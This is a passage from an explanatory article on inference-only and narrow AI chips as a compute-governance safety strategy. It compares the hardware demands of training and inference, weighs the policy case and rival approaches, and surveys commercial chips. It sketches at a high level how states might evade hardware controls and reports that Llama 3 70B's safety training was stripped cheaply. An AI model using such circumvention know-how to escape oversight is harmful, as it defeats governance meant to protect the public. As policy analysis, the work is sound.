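# Inference-only and narrow AI chips as a strategy for safety

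## What training and running an AI model demand of a chip

Inference-only chips can run a finished AI model but cannot practically train a new one at scale. Narrow accelerators are useful for little beyond one task, one family of models or a single model. A proposal in AI safety would steer investment toward these two kinds of chip. The standard AI chip, the data-centre GPU, can both train and run models, so a company that buys a hundred thousand GPUs to answer customers' questions has also bought much of what it needs to build its own model. Chips that could only run models would, in theory, let the use of AI spread without increasing the number of companies and states that can develop the most capable systems.

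Inference-only chips can work as a safety strategy only if training a model and running it make different enough demands on hardware that a chip can be good at running models and bad at training them. The demands do differ, but one of the two stages of running a model makes almost the same demands as training, and several of the remaining differences come from engineering habits that can change.

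### Weights, chips and memory

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, arranged in tables called matrices. Text goes in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The software turns each token into a list of numbers, multiplies that list by one matrix after another, and ends with a probability for every token that might come next. Meta's LLaMA 3-70B, for example, whose design is public, has 80 layers and about 70 billion weights. Three large matrices in each layer hold 56 billion of those weights in total, according to *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs*, a chapter of the 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Training means producing or changing the weights by computation on data or feedback. Inference means running a model whose weights are already set to get outputs.

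Training and running an AI model consist almost entirely of multiplication and addition. A GPU (graphics processing unit) does thousands of these operations at once and runs whatever program its owner writes. A custom chip, or ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), has circuits laid out for a narrower set of operations. This saves energy, but *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (Xu, Banerjee and Gupta, 2025) points out that operations an ASIC does not support may have to run on an ordinary processor. Google's TPUs are custom chips for neural networks that both train and run models.

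Memory matters as much as arithmetic, because the arithmetic circuits can't work until numbers reach them. On-chip memory (SRAM) sits on the same piece of silicon as the circuits. It is extremely fast but small. One chip that relies on it entirely has 230 MB. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor in the same package. It is slower but far larger. NVIDIA lists 80 GB of it on the H100, a GPU that is still the usual baseline, with a bandwidth (the amount of data the chip can read per second) of 3.35 terabytes per second. The links between chips, called the interconnect, are slower still, at up to 900 GB per second between neighbouring H100s.

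### Running a model

Suppose a user pastes in an 8,000-token document and asks for a rewrite. In the first stage of inference, called prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt in parallel. It fetches a block of weights from memory, applies it to all 8,000 tokens, and moves on to the next block. It also saves some intermediate results for each token, called keys and values, so that it doesn't have to recompute them when processing later tokens. For LLaMA 3-70B, this key-value cache takes about 160 kB per token at 8 bits per number.

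The second stage, decode, generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before it. The chip has to read all the weights again for each token.

At 8 bits, or one byte, per weight, LLaMA 3-70B takes up 70 GB and just fits on an H100. Reading the weights for each token takes 21 milliseconds at 3.35 TB per second, so a single user gets at most 48 tokens a second, however fast the chip can multiply. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* lists the chip at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Each token requires roughly two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition, or 140 billion. The chip's arithmetic units could therefore support about 14,000 tokens a second, and serving a single user takes about a third of one per cent of that capacity.

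Prefill requires the same 140 billion operations per token, but at full speed the H100 would process the 8,000-token prompt in under 0.6 seconds, because it uses each weight it reads for thousands of tokens. Generating 8,000 tokens in response would take nearly three minutes.

Engineers express this with the roofline model, which *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) states as

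attainable speed = min(P, B × I)

where P is the chip's peak arithmetic speed, B its memory bandwidth, and I the arithmetic intensity of the program, meaning the operations it performs per byte it reads. For an H100 at 8 bits, P divided by B is 591. A program that does fewer than 591 operations per byte runs at the speed of memory; one that does more runs at the speed of arithmetic. Decode for one user does about two.

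One remedy is to serve many users at once, so that each reading of the weights yields a token for every user. On these figures, about 300 simultaneous users would bring the weight multiplications up to the H100's arithmetic limit. But each user has a separate cache, which the chip must also read. A conversation of 32,000 tokens has a cache of 5.3 GB. For every new token, the H100 takes 1.6 milliseconds to read that cache and 0.07 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. How To Scale Your Model finds that memory bandwidth limits LLaMA 3-70B in almost every serving configuration it considers. Caches for 240 such conversations would also take up 1.3 TB, many times the size of the weights.

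Between 2012 and 2022, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold, according to Ma and Patterson (2026) in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*. This widening gap is why chip designers see an opportunity for hardware built around decode, apart from any concern about safety.

### Training a model

Training begins with a forward pass, which is much the same computation as prefill. The model reads a stretch of text and, at each position, assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The software compares these probabilities with the tokens that actually follow to calculate the loss, which measures the size of the error.

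Then comes the backward pass. Starting from the loss and going back through the layers, the chip works out a gradient for every weight: how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Each matrix needs two multiplications here where the forward pass needed one. The first yields the gradients for the matrix's own weights. The second yields the gradients for the matrix's inputs, which the layer before it needs in order to compute its own. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives the usual rule from this: two operations per weight per token going forward and four going back, six in all. (The very first layer has no layer before it and can skip half of the backward work, as Epoch AI's *backward forward FLOP ratio* observes, but in a deep network this hardly matters.)

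Finally, an optimiser, usually one called Adam, adjusts every weight using its gradient and running averages of past gradients. LLaMA 3-70B would go through this cycle about 3.75 million times if it trained on 15 trillion tokens in batches of about 4 million. The whole run takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A single TPU v5p, one of Google's training chips, would need 435 years at full speed, while 8,960 of them running at 40 per cent of full speed would need 44 days.

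Training also has more to remember. *ZeRO* (2019) gave the accounting that most engineers still use, for training with Adam in a mixture of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers:

| What the chips hold | Bytes per weight | For 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Working copy of the weights, 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB |
| Precise copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 280 GB |
| Adam's two running averages, 32-bit | 8 | 560 GB |
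| Total | 16 | 1,120 GB |

So a model that fits on one H100 for inference needs at least fourteen for training, before counting activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass. Inference can discard most activations immediately, but the backward pass needs them, so the chips must either store or recompute them. Even when training stores fairly few of them, How To Scale Your Model puts them at 21 TB for LLaMA 3-70B, far more than everything in the table.

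Training at scale is limited mostly by arithmetic rather than memory. All 21.6 TB would fit on 225 TPUs, but nobody trains that way because the run would take about 1,750 days. Developers use thousands of chips to get enough arithmetic, which leaves them with memory to spare. Spread over 8,960 chips, the same data comes to 2.4 GB each. Limiting each chip's memory would therefore constrain training less than limiting its arithmetic, at least against an opponent with many chips and good links between them.

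### What the chips send each other

Developers speed up training by splitting each batch among groups of chips. Each group computes gradients from only its own share of the text, so the groups must add their gradients together before updating the weights. There is one gradient per weight, which comes to 140 GB at 16 bits for a 70-billion-parameter model. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) sets out the standard method of summing, in which each complete copy of the model sends and receives nearly twice that amount, about 280 GB, at every step. NVIDIA reports steps of about nine seconds when training LLaMA 3-70B on anywhere from 128 to 2,048 H100s, so each copy sends and receives about 30 GB per second for weeks.

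The links can carry the gradients while the chips are still computing, so the exchange adds no time unless it takes longer than the arithmetic. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, from How To Scale Your Model, calculates that the links become the bottleneck once the number of tokens per chip in each step falls below C/W, the chip's arithmetic speed divided by its link speed. For a TPU v5p using its links in one dimension, the threshold is 2,550 tokens, and links ten times slower would raise it to 25,500. Since very large batches bring diminishing returns, slow links limit how many chips can usefully work together on one run, though splitting up the model as well as the text relaxes the limit.

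Copies of a trained model don't need to exchange data with each other. The machine sends out only tokens, and a token from LLaMA 3's vocabulary of 128,256 fits in three bytes. At 48 tokens a second, each user receives less than 150 bytes a second, roughly 200 million times less than the flow of gradients during training.

The comparison slightly understates how much inference depends on links between chips, because a large model has to be spread over several chips even to run. Those chips pass activations back and forth within every layer. The messages are small, 16 kB for one LLaMA 3-70B token, but the next multiplication cannot start until they arrive. Ma and Patterson conclude that delay matters more than bandwidth for decode, and Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* reaches the same conclusion for fast inference generally. Some of the newest models need much larger groups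 of chips. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only a few of many sub-networks, and Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, describe the Chinese developer DeepSeek spreading one such model over 144 GPUs for decode. Efficient inference at that scale needs fast links, but among hundreds of chips rather than tens of thousands.

### Physical differences and habits

Training by gradients requires a backward pass as well as the forward pass used in inference, and the backward pass accounts for two-thirds of training's arithmetic. It consists of matrix multiplications, the same operation that inference needs, so a chip that does the forward pass quickly also has the right circuits for the backward pass.

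Sixteen bytes per weight is a convention, and the figure varies. In a lecture on large-model training, Narayanan counts 18 for NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B, because its developers kept the gradients at 32 bits. *How To Scale Your Model* uses 10. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes optimisers that save memory by keeping coarser statistics than Adam, and *Systems for Parallel and Distributed Large-Model Deep Learning Training* (2023) describes moving the 32-bit copies and the weight update onto an ordinary processor with ordinary memory. The AI chip then holds only the 16-bit weights and the data it is processing.

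The numerical precision used in training is also partly habit. Inference tolerates coarse numbers well, and halving the bits per weight doubles the maximum decode speed that memory allows. Training has traditionally needed finer numbers because each update is tiny and rounding can wipe it out. But *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) records a shift in training between 2019 and 2025 from 32-bit to 16-bit and partly to 8-bit numbers, and NVIDIA's nine-second steps are for 8-bit training. A chip limited to 8-bit arithmetic would have been a poor choice for training in 2019 but would be much less awkward now. Groups of chips must combine their results somehow, but exchanging gradients at every step is a choice, and developers have begun to experiment with looser schedules.

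The demands of inference also depend on current design conventions. Decode is limited by bandwidth because current models generate one token at a time. Ma and Patterson point to diffusion models, which generate all the tokens together and then refine them over several rounds. These models need more arithmetic but not more bandwidth. If they became standard, the best inference chip would look more like a training chip.

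One difference that does seem physical is that training rewrites all of a model's weights at every step, while inference only reads them. Ma and Patterson suggest storing weights in stacked flash memory, which would hold about ten times as much as HBM but wears out with repeated writing. This would work well for a model whose weights stay the same for months, but very badly for 3.75 million rounds of updates. However, someone determined to train on such a system could keep the weights in whatever ordinary memory it still had.

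Prefill is the harder problem for an inference-only chip. *How To Scale Your Model* describes it as almost identical to training in its balance of arithmetic and memory, and a chip that reads long prompts quickly needs the same dense arithmetic as a training run. However, large operators already tend to put prefill and decode on separate machines. A chip meant only for decode can give up most of its arithmetic capacity, which is what training needs most, with little effect on its users.

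## The case for steering investment toward chips that cannot train

Chip companies already design hardware around decode because it is profitable. The safety proposal would have governments and philanthropists push these companies further, from chips that are good at inference to chips that cannot train. The reasoning comes from an older idea about how to manage dangerous technologies.

### Differential technology development

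In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that bans could stop most dangerous technologies. If a technology is feasible and lucrative, somebody will probably build it, and in the worst cases a single violation of a ban could be fatal. Governments and funders have more influence over how fast technologies arrive, and in what order, than over whether they arrive. Bostrom therefore proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, that would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons.

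Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* has a similar definition, which McAleese (2022) quotes in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, but it puts more weight on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable, permanent catastrophe. Bostrom also points out that work on one technology can lead to another. His example is brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, people who try to build an emulation may end up with "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods and would probably be a worse outcome. Inference-only chips could have a similar effect, because money for them would pay for better memory, packaging and low-precision arithmetic, which makers of training chips could also use.

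*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) recommends advancing defensive, safety and substitute technologies. It takes its model from climate policy, where low-emission technologies reduce harm by replacing dirtier ones. An inference-only chip would be a substitute technology. A bank that wants a chatbot needs only inference, and if an inference-only chip supplies it more cheaply than a GPU, the bank has no reason to own hardware that can train.

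Steering investment toward safer technologies works only where someone can foresee a technology's effects and influence its timing. Nielsen (2024) points out in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* that well-informed people often disagree about which technologies reduce risk. Many analysts thought the missile shield Ronald Reagan proposed would make a nuclear first strike more likely, even though it looked defensive. Bostrom's own 2002 list of technologies to promote included surveillance and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The same doubt applies to inference-only chips. They reduce risk if the main danger is the number of actors who can train frontier models, but they increase it if the main danger is misuse of existing models, because they make inference cheaper.

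### Scher and Thiergart's case

Probably the fullest argument for such chips is four paragraphs in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report of more than 140 pages on how countries such as the United States and China could check each other's compliance with a treaty on AI. If the treaty banned training runs above a certain size, inspectors would have to establish what the chips in a data centre were doing as well as count them, because a GPU runs whatever program its owner gives it. Preferably, they would do this without seeing any secrets. They would have less to do if they could exclude every facility that is incapable of a large training run. Size alone is a poor test, because several sites with 5,000 chips each might train a model together. It would be better to exclude facilities because their chips cannot train.

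Existing inference chips don't meet this standard. Their designers wanted to make inference cheap, not to make training difficult, whereas a treaty needs chips that even a state determined to cheat couldn't use for training. Some are awkward to train on because they run operations in a fixed order suited to inference and lack the operations needed for the backward pass. Scher and Thiergart expect that a highly competent adversary could get around this by running the missing operations on other chips or approximating them. They think the chips would be more useful for domestic regulation, since an AI company has fewer resources than a state, is more likely to obey the law, and has employees who might report violations.

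Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of inference-only chips as medium and estimate that development would take one to four years. The lower end of that range looks optimistic, because elsewhere in the report they estimate two years or more for design and testing, before mass production. They also warn that the task may prove "extremely difficult or effectively impossible", because researchers will keep improving their training methods and may tailor them to these chips.

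They argue that investing in AI chips in general could speed up dangerous progress or help dangerous actors obtain AI. They consider investing in specialised chips that can do only some operations "likely better", since these might carry little risk while still letting society benefit from AI. This compares inference-only chips with ordinary AI chips, and leaves open whether inference-only chips are better than no new chips. The claim also covers flexible chips with added security that limits what they do, which many people would see as an alternative to inference-only chips.

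The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) recommends "Plan A", a deal under which the United States and China would delay superintelligence until 2040. Plan A mainly regulates data-centre chips, but it could extend to phones and laptops. Its planners estimate that 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, linked together, could train one frontier model, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Nobody could assemble that many devices in secret today. But at current growth rates, production of consumer hardware would double by the mid-2030s. If production were on course to reach about twice its current level, one option under Plan A would be to redesign consumer chips so that they could not train AI. Another would be cap-and-trade, a system of limited and tradable permits. The two might also be combined,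 with a cap on ordinary chips but not on redesigned ones.

Consumer chips look like an easier target than data-centre chips. Few people want to train a large model on a phone, and each phone contributes very little. If a redesign cut every device's training performance to a tenth, the share of the world's devices needed for a frontier model would rise from 5–10 per cent to 50–100 per cent, more than anyone could obtain. A million data-centre chips with the same reduction would still be equivalent to 100,000 unmodified ones.

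### Ways to steer investment

Sandbrink and colleagues mention research funding, regulation, philanthropy and corporate policy as possible levers. In *Preparing for Launch*, the Institute for Progress calls for similar public investment because it sees too few projects using AI to build technologies that favour defenders. For chips, the main options are grants, purchase commitments, public procurement, lighter licensing and treaty exemptions.

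Customers already pay for specialised inference chips, which are part of what the strategy needs. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) described training and inference hardware as separate though overlapping markets, in which specialised chips gain performance by giving up flexibility. But a buyer choosing between two chips that are equally good at inference will prefer the one that can also train, because it is easier to resell and leaves room for a change of plan. Governments or funders would have to make up for the value a chip loses by being unable to train.

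Grants are best suited to designing and testing prototypes, since they are tiny compared with the industry's own spending. In 2018 DARPA, the US military's research agency, committed $1.5 billion to a microelectronics research programme. *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) warns that even this may be far too little for hardware based on new materials, which takes 10 to 20 years to develop. Itay Knaan Harpaz, in *We need a hardware moratorium now* (2026), cites a projection that the largest cloud companies' capital spending will exceed $500 billion in 2026 alone, over 300 times DARPA's commitment.

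Under a purchase commitment, a government promises to buy a certain number of chips once they meet a specification, so the manufacturer can invest knowing it has a customer. The specification would have to cover training as well as inference. For example, the government might hire a team to spend several months trying to train a model on the chips, and pay the manufacturer only if training cost at least a hundred times as much as on GPUs. Public bodies could apply the same test to the chips they already buy for hospitals, universities and ministries.

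Rules could shift more investment toward inference-only chips than subsidies could. If ordinary AI chips need an export licence, registration or regular inspections and inference-only chips don't, every buyer who only wants inference can avoid those requirements by choosing an inference-only chip. Plan A's unlimited allowance for redesigned consumer chips would work this way, as would a treaty that exempted inference-only data centres from inspections. However, an exemption also gives manufacturers a reason to make chips that barely qualify, and it gives a state that has secretly worked out how to train on exempt chips a reason to buy as many as it can.

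### The argument in five premises

The case for steering investment toward inference-only chips depends on five premises:

1. A chip can run models well and train them badly.
2. It stays bad at training even when skilled people try to train on it and when training methods change.
3. Progress at the frontier needs the kind of computation that the chip cannot do.
4. Steering money to such chips does not add to the world's training capacity.
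5. Wider access to finished models does more good than harm.

Premise 1 could fail for engineering reasons alone. If every chip that runs models at a competitive price also trains them at about the same cost as a GPU, there is no chip of the intended kind to invest in. The most likely reason would be prefill, which demands a lot of arithmetic, as training does. The relevant measure is the training penalty, which is how many times more a training run costs on a given chip than on hardware made for training. One commercially successful inference chip with a large training penalty would be enough to establish the premise.

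To refute premise 2, someone would have to train a large model on such chips at a price they could afford. They might borrow a few GPUs for the missing operations, approximate the backward pass, or invent a method that doesn't need one. Engineers settle a chip's design years before most copies are in use, and the chips then run for years more, so researchers would have a long time to adapt their training methods to them. The chips may also have to make training much harder to deter anyone. Scher and Thiergart, discussing a different safeguard, remark that doubling the training time or the number of chips needed might not deter a state.

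Premise 3 would be false if a developer could reach the frontier mainly by running models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for governance. This is partly because models can get better results by computing for longer on each question, and partly because fine-tuning, a relatively short round of further training on a finished model, is becoming more powerful. The premise depends on how much of the work of frontier development could move to inference chips. If 20 per cent could, a developer would still need most of the GPUs. If 95 per cent could, it would need only a twentieth as many.

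Premise 4 concerns whether the money adds to training capacity, which depends on what the new chips replace. Suppose a company owns 100,000 GPUs and uses 60,000 of them to serve customers. If it moves that work to inference-only chips, it can train on all 100,000 GPUs instead of 40,000. But if the new chips take up factory space and memory that would otherwise have gone into GPUs, manufacturers make fewer GPUs. The premise fails if inference-only chips free more GPUs for training than they displace from production. It also fails if techniques developed for inference chips lead to much better training chips, as in Bostrom's point about brain emulation.

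Premise 5 would be false if most of the harm came from people using models that already exist. Knaan Harpaz reports that researchers removed the safety training from Llama 3 70B in under an hour on one GPU, for less than $2.50, while preserving its general capabilities. An inference-only chip would run the altered model just as well as the original. Making all new chips inference-only wouldn't prevent such alterations, since one old GPU is enough.

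The case requires five uncertain claims to all be true. If each had an 80 per cent chance, independently of the others, all five would hold only about a third of the time. Some errors would also be worse than others. If no chip turns out to run models well and train them badly, a funder loses the cost of some prototypes. If governments exempt millions of these chips from inspection and someone then learns to train on them, those governments will have spread uninspected training capacity to many more actors.

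But the premises can also hold in part. Nielsen defends imperfect bans by comparing them to house locks, which are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. A chip that made training ten times as expensive might not stop a large state, but it could make a frontier model unaffordable for a start-up or a small country. That would be a substantial gain for a supporter who mainly wants to limit the number of frontier developers.

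### Rival approaches

Some people would rather stop AI hardware from improving at all. Knaan Harpaz proposes completely halting the production and sale of new accelerators for data-centre training clusters. Governments would enforce the halt through agreements with chip factories and export controls on the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes these machines. Harpaz argues that ideas and code spread freely and a data centre is easy to hide, but an advanced chip factory costs more than $20 billion and is hard to hide. Existing chips would keep serving customers, but training runs would stop growing for lack of new hardware. If better algorithms accumulated in the meantime, governments could lift the halt gradually to avoid a sudden jump in capability.

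Knaan Harpaz estimates that the proposal would cost trillions of dollars, partly because weather modelling, medical imaging and much other science use the same GPUs. Harpaz also concedes that China might not cooperate, that existing chips might be enough for dangerous training runs, and that a halt would achieve little if models became more capable mainly by thinking for longer on ordinary hardware.

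Bostrom's reason for steering technologies instead of banning them is weaker for chips than for most technologies. He was especially pessimistic about banning technologies that don't need rare materials or large manufacturing plants, but advanced chips need some of the most expensive plants in the world. Nielsen thinks it might take competitors well over a decade to replicate ASML's technology. The general worries about more hardware, as summarised in *Superintelligence 27*, are that it would bring powerful AI sooner, let developers rely on brute force instead of understanding, and give small and less cautious projects a better chance. McAleese shares the concern about small projects but doubts that anyone could easily slow the industry down, given chip manufacturers' incentives, and sees more promise in limiting large amounts of hardware to trustworthy organisations. Bostrom suggested that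 existing hardware might be good enough to provide most of hardware's social benefits, but the reading group's guide reports Kenzi Amodei's objection that people in the 1960s could have thought the same about theirs.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) makes a narrower argument against building up hardware. Plan A is a proposed deal that would pause progress in AI software from about 2030, while the world's computing power grew about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal collapsed after that, developers would resume their research with around 10,000 times as much computing power, and AI might improve far faster than if there had never been a deal. A stockpile of inference-only chips would be less dangerous than one of GPUs, but only if AI research still depended on training.

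A halt on chip production and inference-only chips could work together. Knaan Harpaz's moratorium covers accelerators destined for training clusters, but a manufacturer can't tell where a GPU will end up or how it will be used. If inference-only chips existed, governments could stop GPU production while the supply of inference kept growing, which would remove much of the cost of a halt and probably much of the political opposition to it.

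Another approach is to keep flexible chips and control what people do with them. Scher and Thiergart describe Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, or FlexHEG, which puts a secure processor beside an ordinary AI chip. The processor can save snapshots of the chip's memory for checking or control which other chips it communicates with, and an enclosure can destroy the chip if someone tampers with it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses chips that issue signed certificates showing a workload's size or the chip's active hours. A regulator could use these to check whether a training run had crossed a legal threshold.

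Unlike with inference-only chips, governments using FlexHEG could change the rules when training methods changed. They could also add the secure processor to existing chips, which Scher and Thiergart think would take one to three years. But FlexHEG depends on the security of the device, and a state that has the chips has plenty of time to look for a way into the enclosure or to extract the secret keys that make certificates trustworthy. An inference-only chip has no such keys to steal, because its limits are built into its circuits. Both approaches become less effective if training and inference come to look alike. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that telling the two apart on a flexible chip depends on differences in their patterns of computation, which may shrink. A regulator could respond by writing a new rule for FlexHEG chips, but could not redesign inference-only chips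 that had already been sold.

Advocates of open access to all compute reject the strategy's aim. If only a few companies can train frontier models, everyone with inference-only chips depends on those companies, and on the governments that control them, for every new model. A university that wanted to test a safety technique by training a model from scratch, or a country that wanted a model built around its own language, would need permission.

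Plan A regulates chips heavily, but it also takes this concern seriously. Its planners fear that one company or government could use AI to dominate everyone else, so they want more frontier developers, all working under a shared limit on capability. According to the Astral Codex Ten essay, they forecast that in 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power. The companies would also have to publish the research behind their models. On this view, having more frontier developers can make the world safer if a treaty limits how capable their models are. Without such a treaty, inference-only chips make sense mainly for people who think many frontier developers are more dangerous than a few very powerful ones.

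## Kinds of specialised AI chip and what each gives up

Premise 1 is that a chip can run models well and train them badly. Existing designs differ mainly in how much the owner can change after the chip leaves the factory. The owner of a GPU can change the program, the kind of model and the weights. Makers of other chips fix the schedule of operations, the kind of model, or even the weights. These choices save energy or make the chip faster, but some barely affect its ability to train models.

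Most products sold as inference chips are inference-optimised rather than inference-only: their designers made inference cheap or fast without trying to prevent training.

### Flexible GPUs

A GPU runs a model as a long series of small programs called kernels, and its owner can rewrite any of them. This flexibility takes extra time and energy. Unless the software merges neighbouring kernels, the chip writes each kernel's intermediate results to memory and reads them back for the next. Xu and colleagues note that this traffic can use much of the energy. A long kernel can also delay a short, urgent one, which makes it hard to reply quickly to every user. These delays matter much less in training, where no users are waiting.

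Even GPUs are becoming more specialised. NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra, on sale since 2025, does 64-bit arithmetic at roughly a thirtieth of the speed of the earlier Blackwell chip, because NVIDIA used the space for 4-bit arithmetic. Physicists and engineers need 64-bit precision, but they are a small part of NVIDIA's market. A manufacturer will evidently make its best chip much worse at something few customers need. NVIDIA has less reason to give up training performance, because the companies that train large models are among its biggest customers.

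### Separate versions for training and inference

Google's first TPU, which it began using in 2015, could only do inference. It multiplied 8-bit whole numbers, which were far too coarse for the training methods of the time. Since then Google has roughly alternated between designs aimed at training and designs aimed at inference, according to ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). For the eighth generation it designed one of each, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, give these specifications:

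| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 4-bit operations per second | 12.6 quadrillion | 10.1 quadrillion |
| High-bandwidth memory | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 6.5 TB/s | 8.6 TB/s |
| On-chip memory | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Chips in one pod | 9,600 | 1,152 |

Google's 8i inference chip has 80 per cent of the arithmetic capacity of its 8t training chip and a third more memory. The 8i can do about 1,170 operations for each byte it reads, against 1,930 for the 8t, so it leaves less of its arithmetic capacity unused during decode. When Google's presenters showed the two designs without labels at Hot Chips, a chip-design conference, most of the audience correctly identified the inference chip, which is larger and has eight stacks of memory instead of six.

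The bigger difference is in the network. The 8t uses a torus, a grid in which each chip links directly to its neighbours and every row loops back on itself. This suits training, where chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours. A mixture-of-experts model has to send each token to whichever chips hold the right sub-networks. In a torus of 1,024 chips, a message may need 16 hops, while the 8i's network, called Boardfly, needs at most seven. Boardfly doesn't prevent chips from adding up gradients, but an 8i pod is about an eighth the size of an 8t pod. Google has built a separate network that can join 134,000 of the training chips.

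Google presents the 8i as able to train models as well as run them. Gupta and Mugazambi say that both chips "support the full AI lifecycle" and that Google designed the 8i partly for post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a useful product. Existing TPU code runs on both chips. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* labels the 8i a chip for inference and reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks.

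*Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) announced two more versions on 9 November 2026. Their names are a poor guide to what the chips can do. Google intends the 8tx for confidential inference and small-scale training, while the 8i Max has twice the arithmetic capacity of the 8i and more than the 8t. Google Cloud still listed all four chips as "coming soon" that month. The newest TPU its customers could rent was the seventh-generation Ironwood, which Google sells for both training and inference.

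Microsoft markets its Maia 200 chip for inference alone, while its first AI chip, Maia 100, was for both training and inference, according to NAND Research's *Microsoft Azure Maia 200*. Microsoft has installed Maia 200 in its own data centres, where it runs OpenAI's models. Microsoft's *Maia 200* reports that the chip delivers 30 per cent more performance per dollar than the newest other hardware the company uses.

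Maia 200 is designed mainly for low-precision arithmetic. *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture* (Dighe and Levin, 2026) gives a peak of 10.1 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, half that speed at 8 bits and an eighth at 16 bits. The 16-bit speed, 1.26 quadrillion operations a second, is still higher than an H100's, so it need not be a serious handicap for training. At 8 bits, which developers now use for part of training, Maia 200 is about two and a half times as fast as an H100.

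Maia 200's network is also a limited obstacle to training. Dighe and Levin explain that inference needs only moderate coordination between chips, so Microsoft left out the network that joins separate groups of chips in a training cluster. But a single group can contain 6,144 chips, each with about three times the link bandwidth of an H100. If such a group reached 40 per cent of its peak 16-bit speed, it could do all the arithmetic for training LLaMA 3-70B in 24 days. It might fall well short of 40 per cent because Microsoft wrote the software for inference, but programmers could address this without changing the chip. Maia 200 already supports PyTorch, the most widely used framework for training, and lets programmers write their own kernels.

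Amazon, by contrast, has moved from separate chips for training and inference to one that does both. It introduced Inferentia for inference in 2019 and later added Trainium for training. The second Inferentia and the first Trainium had the same processor cores and amount of memory, and differed mainly in their links to other chips. Amazon's more recent AI chips have all been called Trainium. Amazon's *Trainium3 UltraServers now available* (2025) advertises systems of up to 144 linked chips for both training and inference, and Constellation Research's *AWS launches AI factory service, Trainium 3 with Trainium 4 on deck* (2025) reports heavy use of Trainium for inference.

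Trainium3 is also good at inference. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that the chip does more inference per dollar than NVIDIA's GB300, a Blackwell Ultra system, on the InferenceX benchmark. So a chip can be cheap at inference without giving up training. This makes the safety proposal harder to carry out, because an inference-only chip would have to compete with flexible chips that are already cheap to run.

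### Fixed schedules and on-chip memory

A GPU has circuits that schedule data fetches and operations while a program runs. Groq, an American chip company, moved this scheduling into the compiler, the software that translates a program for the chip. The compiler sets in advance what every part of the chip will do in each clock cycle and when each number will arrive, even from another chip. The hardware therefore needs no circuits for prediction or waiting, and a given task always takes the same time.

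This only works if memory is equally predictable, so Groq keeps the weights in on-chip memory. Its first chip reads this memory at about 80 TB per second, 24 times the H100's bandwidth, so users get their tokens much sooner than they would from a GPU. But each chip has only 230 MB of it. LLaMA 3-70B at 8 bits just fits on one H100, but it needs racks of Groq chips, around 300 in total, for its weights alone.

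Memory is also the main obstacle to training. With the conventional 16 bytes per weight, a 70-billion-parameter model would need about 4,900 Groq chips, not counting activations. The fixed schedule is much less of a problem, since training repeats the same operations millions of times on blocks of text of the same length. Someone would have to write a compiler to schedule the backward pass, but only once.

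Cerebras, another American company, makes a chip that relies on on-chip memory but can also train models. Each chip is made from a whole silicon wafer, the disc that manufacturers normally cut into dozens of chips. The WSE-3 is 57 times the size of an H100, with 900,000 cores and 44 GB of on-chip memory, according to *Cerebras Inference* (Willison, 2024). To train a large model, Cerebras keeps the weights in a separate memory unit and sends them to the wafer one layer at a time. The wafer sends back gradients, and the memory unit updates the weights. The connection is far slower than on-chip memory, but training uses each weight for thousands of tokens at a time, so the wafer can keep computing while the next weights arrive.

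A small on-chip memory is therefore a strong obstacle only if the chip also has slow connections to any larger memory. A specification for inference-only chips that capped on-chip memory but not the speed of these connections would still allow Cerebras's method.

### Chips for one architecture

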